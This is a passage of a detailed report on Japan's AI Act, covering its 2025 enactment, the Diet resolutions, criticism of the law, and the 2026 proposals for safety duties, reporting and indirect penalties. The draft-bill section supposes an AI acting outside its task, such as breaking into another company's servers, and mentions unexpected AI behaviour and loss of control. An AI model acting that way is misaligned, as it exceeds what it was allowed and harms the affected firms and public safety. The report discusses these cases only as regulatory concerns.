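The lower house passed the bill on 24 April. The upper house took it up in a plenary session on 16 May, and its cabinet committee adopted a supplementary resolution on 27 May. The full chamber passed the bill by a majority the next day. The Japan News listed five parties in favour: the governing LDP and Komeito, and the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party and Democratic Party for the People.

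Ishiba's dependence on opposition votes in the lower house did not lead to stronger powers over companies. Articles 7 and 16, the two provisions that matter most to AI companies, became law as officials had worded them for the Bureau in January, unchanged by the end of the consultation or the Diet's scrutiny. Jiji Press explained the lack of penalties much as the study group had, as a way to avoid discouraging technological development.

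The government promulgated the Act on 4 June. Most of it, including Articles 7 and 16, took effect that day. The chapters on the Basic Plan and the headquarters took effect on 1 September, because officials had wanted up to three months to prepare.

### The supplementary resolutions

Both cabinet committees attached supplementary resolutions, which are nonbinding lists of requests to the government. The lower house committee made 15 requests, and the upper house committee made 20, many of them repeated from the lower house list.

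| Subject | Lower house committee, 24 April | Upper house committee, 27 May |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Promote research and development | Same request |
| Deepfake pornography | Enforce existing laws strictly, protect victims and press websites to remove illegal material | Also make it easier for victims to file complaints, and educate people to prevent harm |
| Companies that ignore guidance | Consider effective measures where serious risks may arise | Consider effective measures without that condition, and cover foreign companies |
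| New risks beyond existing laws and guidelines | Consider regulation in proportion to the risk | Same request |
| Employment | No separate request | Study the effects on jobs and support retraining |
| Data centres | No separate request | Plan them around electricity supply and inform local residents |

In their resolutions, the committees asked the state to promote research on alignment, which means making AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. Of all their requests, this is the closest to the worry that people might lose control of advanced AI, but it places no demands on developers. The committees were much more specific about deepfake pornography, especially images of children, and set out whom the government should protect and what it should ask of websites. Lawmakers could point to victims and existing offences in that area, while loss of control was still only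 a prospect.

The request about companies that ignore guidance mattered most to the later debate on penalties. Both committees recognised that a company might refuse to follow the state's guidance, and asked the government to consider "effective measures" in response. An indirect penalty, imposed for defying a demand or order, would be one such measure, though neither committee mentioned penalties. The upper house committee's request also covered foreign companies. That committee also wanted officials to gather information quickly from companies and users so that they could detect accidents early. Both committees told officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive demands for disclosure from companies.

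The committees were more cautious about new regulation than the officials who drafted the review clause. They asked the government to consider it once a new risk had materialised that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, whereas the officials had been prepared to act when a risk was expected to materialise. The difference may not matter much for fraud, where the police can learn from early cases, but it matters more for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because an attack might be the first clear evidence of the risk.

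Both committees also asked for an expert body to advise the headquarters, with members who understood the ethical, legal and social questions that AI raises. The government's new expert panel began meeting in September 2025, again with Matsuo as chair.

### Criticism of the enacted law

Keita Nakayama of Waseda University presented an early academic critique of the Act at a conference in November 2025. In *Trends and Essential Issues in Japan's Science and Technology Law and Policy on AI* (2025), Nakayama accepted that leaving out penalties could help protect Japan's research and competitiveness, but argued that the law's vagueness might hold back innovation because companies could not tell from it which conduct was legal or what precautions they should take.

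This challenges the study group's belief that a light law would encourage cautious Japanese firms. Nakayama offered it as a possibility and gave no evidence that any company had held back. The Act also bans very little, so a company's doubts about whether a product is legal are more likely to come from copyright, privacy or industry-specific law. Article 7 does create some uncertainty, because it does not specify how much cooperation a company owes. The government responded to the wider problem with the guidelines under Article 13. Companies can learn from them what precautions officials expect, but not how a court would rule.

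Nakayama also objected that the Act leaves liability unclear. It does not say whether the developer, supplier or owner of an AI product is responsible if the product injures someone, and neither the headquarters nor the guidelines can decide who must pay compensation. Nakayama noted that specialists were already debating the question for self-driving cars and medical AI. The drafters had left such matters to other laws, so an injured person would have to rely on those.

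A third objection, from Nakayama, was that the Act did not do enough to require ministries to work together and that their usual divisions might reappear. The government had a stronger case here. Officials had justified the headquarters to the Bureau partly by arguing that AI policy crossed several ministries' boundaries, and the Act makes every minister a member. But officials may still work separately even if their ministers meet. Both Diet committees shared this concern and asked the government to overcome the divisions and to recruit AI specialists from the private sector.

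Despite these objections, Nakayama saw value in moving from guidelines alone to a statute. The Act gave officials a legal basis for acting on AI risks, and Nakayama expected it to influence industry-specific laws. Nakayama also thought the review clause had brought risk-based regulation into the Act, but the clause requires only a review and any measures the government then finds necessary. The request to consider risk-based regulation is in the committees' non-binding resolutions.

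## The return of binding rules, September 2025 to December 2026

The new expert panel kept all eight members of the AI Strategy Council and added eight more. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, on 19 September 2025, list sixteen members present. Naoto Ikegai, Shinnosuke Fukuoka and Akiko Murakami had served on the study group. The newcomers included Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo developer Sakana AI. By the second meeting, on 4 November, Takaichi was prime minister, and the minutes list Kimi Onoda as the minister in charge instead of Kiuchi. Later that month, the Cabinet Office was still presenting the Act as a legal system that could be a model for the world.

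### The Act in operation

The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines required by Article 13 on 19 December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026). The communications and economy ministries then published version 1.2 of their AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026. The law firm considered only one of the Act's 28 articles, the duty to cooperate in Article 7, to be effectively addressed to companies. But it warned clients not to ignore the subject, because the guidelines showed what officials expected of them.

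Another law firm, White & Case, took a similar view of the Act itself in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. It described a statute that promotes AI and regulates it "lightly", with principles where the EU has detailed prohibitions. The firm also reported that the government had approved the first AI Basic Plan.

Officials were still relying on voluntary measures in August 2026, when they issued principles urging AI companies, including foreign companies that offer services in Japan, to disclose the data they train on (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026). Individuals had asked for such disclosure in the consultation on the interim report, but companies could still decline.

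By November 2026, officials had acknowledged in an outline for changing the Act that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, the provision on gathering information and analysing harm. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which is separate from Jiji Press, summarised the outline in *Outline of AI Act Review Limits Penalties to Failures to Report or Obey Orders* (2026). The officials did not identify the companies or the inquiries.

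This makes the admission hard to assess. Withholding trade secrets from a general survey is different from ignoring questions about injured users. But the study group had defended a law without penalties by arguing that a statutory duty would impose some discipline by itself, and for at least some companies it had not done so.

### How the review began

The LDP returned to the subject on 19 May 2026 with *AI White Paper 2.0*, written by its subcommittee on AI and web3. The party wanted Japan to become an "AI-driven state" and called for three changes in thinking, including a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". In October, Akihisa Shiozaki, by then state minister at the Cabinet Office, told officials and experts that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation could no longer deal with the problem.

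The government published a draft of the second AI Basic Plan in June, and the cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July. One Asia Lawyers Group highlighted the plan's promise of an "active and constant review" of the AI Act and related rules. This was a firmer commitment than the Act's own review clause, which had set no date. The Japan Association of New Economy, which had opposed penalties in 2025, complained in its *Comments on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026) that the public consultation lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month. The association had made the same complaint about the guidelines.

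Takaichi wanted to promote AI while reviewing the law. On 1 October she called the use of high-performance AI indispensable to Japan's growth strategy and asked ministers for a plan by the end of the year, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030* (2026). A new council on AI and digital reform met three weeks later under Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary. Its five topics included the review of the AI Act, contracts made by AI agents, and work legally reserved for licensed professions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council Holds First Meeting* (2026). The council also invited companies to report regulations that hindered them.

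Officials still thought Japan was slow to adopt AI. They showed the expert panel a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers, in which 46.8% of those in information and communications worked for an employer that had introduced or was testing generative AI. The share was 12.4% in logistics and transport and 8.9% in medicine and care. The survey took place only a month after most of the Act took effect, which was too early to show whether promotion had worked, but it provides a baseline for judging the law.

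The government also kept its preference for existing law and guidelines. In the November outline, officials wrote that the basic policy of promoting research and use did not need to change, and that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate. They gave three reasons for making an exception. First, concern had grown since the start of 2026 about cyberattacks, about terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and about AI behaving in unexpected ways. Second, California and the EU had placed duties on developers. Third, some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under the Act.

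These reasons support different parts of the eventual proposal. The lack of cooperation supports compulsory reporting, but not rules on how companies secure their models. The new dangers support safety measures. The foreign laws weaken the old objection that Japanese rules would discourage companies, because the largest developers already had to meet similar requirements elsewhere.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) again gave Japanese advocates of binding rules an American precedent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it applied from 1 January 2026, according to Trend Micro's guide to SB 53 (2026). It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's revoked order.

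### The first meeting of the working group

The government gave the review to a working group of seven under the expert panel. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group. Three of the other members, Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, had signed the February 2024 draft law, which included inspections and penalties. Naoaki Okazaki came from the Institute of Science Tokyo, Yosuke Okada ran the AI company ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma represented Keidanren. The working group had no member from a consumer organisation, although the 2024 study group had included one.

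At the first meeting, on 28 October, members examined the limits of Article 16. The minutes do not name the speakers, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026) summarizes their remarks in detail. One member thought voluntary information-gathering worked in only some areas, and that the law might now need to require some disclosure. Another questioned whether the article let officials ask for a report when harm was only likely. A third pointed out that industry-specific laws mostly govern the use of AI and do not cover model development or experiments.

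Members also warned against going too far. They said that privacy law and industry-specific laws could handle many problems, and that a company unsure whether the new rules applied to it might hold back. The study group had also feared deterring firms, but this concern was more specific, and a clear threshold would ease it.

Members also worried that if officials could not make foreign companies comply, domestic companies would carry most of the burden. Someone asked how the law would handle open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, when the developer is unknown. Officials would have no company to send an order to, and even a known developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A member also raised emergency orders and direct penalties for cases affecting public safety, which would have gone further than anything the government later proposed.

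The group received a comparison of the compute thresholds in the EU and California. One member expected the compute needed for a given level of ability to fall and wanted to measure ability as well as compute. Japanese officials had made a similar point in 2024 and used it to defer the question. This time they drafted the duties and left the threshold for later.

### The draft of 11 November

On 9 November Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would review the AI Act and related systems. Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, described her remarks to reporters the next day. Her remarks made the review more prominent abroad, but the working group had met before she spoke.

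Two days after the speech, officials presented the group with a scheme of four boxes:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a certain level of performance** | Strong need for binding rules | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The top-left box applies only when both conditions are met. A powerful model that produces a defamatory article falls outside it because defamation is not one of the specified risks. So does a small program that criminals use to write malware, because its performance is too low. For the other three boxes, the government was relying on its AI Guidelines for Business, which it was still rewriting. A separate expert group had been revising the guidelines' list of risks since August and had reached a draft classification by its third meeting. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Risk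 Review Group Reaches Draft Classification After Three Meetings* (2026) noted that officials had withheld their briefing papers from all three meetings.

Officials separated companies that provide AI as a service from those that use it. They wanted to start with providers, which existing laws did not adequately cover, and leave users mainly to criminal law, industry-specific laws and guidance. Providers covered by the new rules would have to take measures against the specified risks and report to the state. The state could recommend further measures and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

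The meeting was closed. According to IT Home's *Japan Considers Penalties for Runaway Frontier AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo report, the government aimed to publish an overall plan by the end of the year and wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it. Officials still had to decide which companies the rules should cover when research, model development and customer services were spread across several firms.

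### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies at the same meeting: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office kept the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI private.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported clear rules, with government oversight, for only the developers of the most advanced models. Its proposed legal duties included reporting serious incidents and publishing or submitting risk reports every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and reports, and proposed that companies' reports to the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any Japanese duty. Anthropic's support carries some weight because it would bear these duties itself. But a large company that already prepares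 such reports for other governments would find them easier to provide than a new competitor would.

Google opposed rigid regulation and asked Japan not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a model. If the government required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit existing rules for reporting cyber incidents and to cover events such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or nationality and whether or not it published its models' weights. Such standards would avoid favouring smaller competitors, but they would conflict with the four-box scheme if they covered AI below the performance threshold.

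The disagreement over release matters because if a duty begins only after release, officials may not learn of a dangerous ability until users already have access to it. An earlier duty may require a developer to delay a product while officials examine a test result that turns out to mean little. Google's limit on incident reports could also leave officials unaware of a serious near miss.

SB Intuitions, the SoftBank group's language-model developer, wanted officials to request only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. It also insisted that the rules apply equally wherever a provider or its servers were located. Otherwise, it argued, companies that took precautions in Japan would have to pay for them while foreign competitors would not. SoftBank had argued much the same in the 2025 consultation.

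### The outline of 18 November

The working group held its third meeting, on 18 November, by circulating papers. The resulting outline listed five matters for the law to cover: a duty to take safety measures, reporting, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. It split reporting into a provider's duty to report serious harm and the state's power to demand information. AISI already evaluated models, but officials did not specify how far its work should expand.

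The split partly settled the dispute about near misses. The provider's duty to report covered serious harm that had occurred, which was close to Google's position. Officials also wanted to collect information quickly when serious harm was only likely. But they would need a reason to ask, so a developer might not disclose a worrying test result until someone else raised concerns.

The most important change from 2025 was a proposal for indirect penalties, which would apply to companies that fail to answer a demand for a report or to comply with the state's instructions. Officials ruled out direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing and using AI. Indirect penalties avoid much of the study group's difficulty with defining technical duties in advance, because officials can wait until a problem appears and then specify what a particular company must do.

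Under the scheme, a provider that neglects its safeguards breaks the law but faces no penalty for the neglect itself. If the model then helps someone carry out an attack, the penalty could come too late to encourage better safeguards. Officials therefore need to be able to recognise inadequate measures before an accident, which is the practical case for giving AISI more to do.

The outline was somewhat inconsistent about when a penalty would apply. In one passage, officials mentioned companies that ignored a recommendation, but their list of legal provisions referred to breaches of reporting duties and orders. The 2024 draft law was similarly ambiguous. Later press accounts describe penalties only after a company disobeys an order.

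Officials limited the specified risks to cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction or explosives, similar misuse, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. In its December 2024 draft, the study group had found no existing law that covered loss of control or harmful relationships between people and chatbots. Including unexpected behaviour brought the law closer to covering loss of control, but harmful relationships with chatbots remained outside it. A chatbot provider could therefore probably still refuse to answer officials after users harmed themselves, unless the case also involved one of the specified risks.

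The rules would cover a foreign service if people used it to a certain extent in Japan. Officials reasoned that domestic law should reach only services that could cause serious harm in the country, and that a company with Japanese users could recognise its obligations. This leaves it unclear whether the rules would cover an unreleased model. A laboratory could discover that a model helps with biological weapons, or lose control of it, before the public in Japan has used it.

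Extending the rules to foreign companies does not make the rules enforceable abroad. The Japanese operations of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the hearing, which means officials would know where to send those companies an order. Developers with no presence in Japan remained as hard to penalise as under the 2024 draft law.

Officials were more lenient toward companies that build another firm's model into their products. They wanted the original provider to take the safety measures, and thought the government should be cautious about imposing the same duties on a business that only uses a model already covered by the law. This would spare many small firms those duties, but it leaves unresolved what should happen when a company offers an open-weight model from an unknown developer, because there may be no original provider to meet them.

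### The draft bill and the proposed penalties

The working group met again on 27 November, and the government presented the outline of a bill to amend the Act. In *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), Jiji Press reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The longer version of the report, published by Tuoi Tre News as *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), adds that operators would have to report serious incidents and that the government could punish businesses that disobeyed its orders.

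According to Kyodo's account, as summarised in IT Home's *Japan Plans to Amend AI Law* (2026), the safety duty would require providers to make their AI refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also have to prevent it from taking actions outside its task, such as breaking into another company's servers. If officials found, for example, that a widely used model gave instructions for making a biological weapon, they would first recommend that its provider strengthen the safeguards. If the provider ignored the recommendation, officials could order it to comply, and it would be punished only if it defied the order. People who use AI would not face these penalties.

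Faisal (2026) reported in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the technology site Paktechstan, that businesses that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to ¥100 million, about $628,000, and individuals up to a year in prison. Faisal also reported on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name companies that failed to comply. AISI would assess models and safeguards. Neither Jiji nor the summary of Kyodo's report gave maximum amounts, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

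| | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | 10^25 operations, for presumed systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| **California** | More than 10^26 operations | $1 million |
| **Japan's draft** | Performance and use in Japan; no figure set | ¥100 million and one year in prison, according to Faisal |

If the figures are right, Japan's maximum fine would be lower than California's and would hardly affect the largest developers. Public naming and prison terms for individuals might worry them more. An inspection power, which the 2025 Act lacks, would help officials check reports they did not believe. An express power to name companies would end the uncertainty about whether Article 16 already allows it.

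Jiji reported that the government wanted to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but gave no date. Faisal expected it in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January. That would fit the October plan, under which the reform council was to publish an interim summary by the end of 2026 and work out stronger AI governance in the new year. The expert panel's schedule also included a third AI Basic Plan around June 2027.

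In early December the government also pursued deregulation. It planned to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to remove obstacles to the use of AI, as Ziegler reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026).
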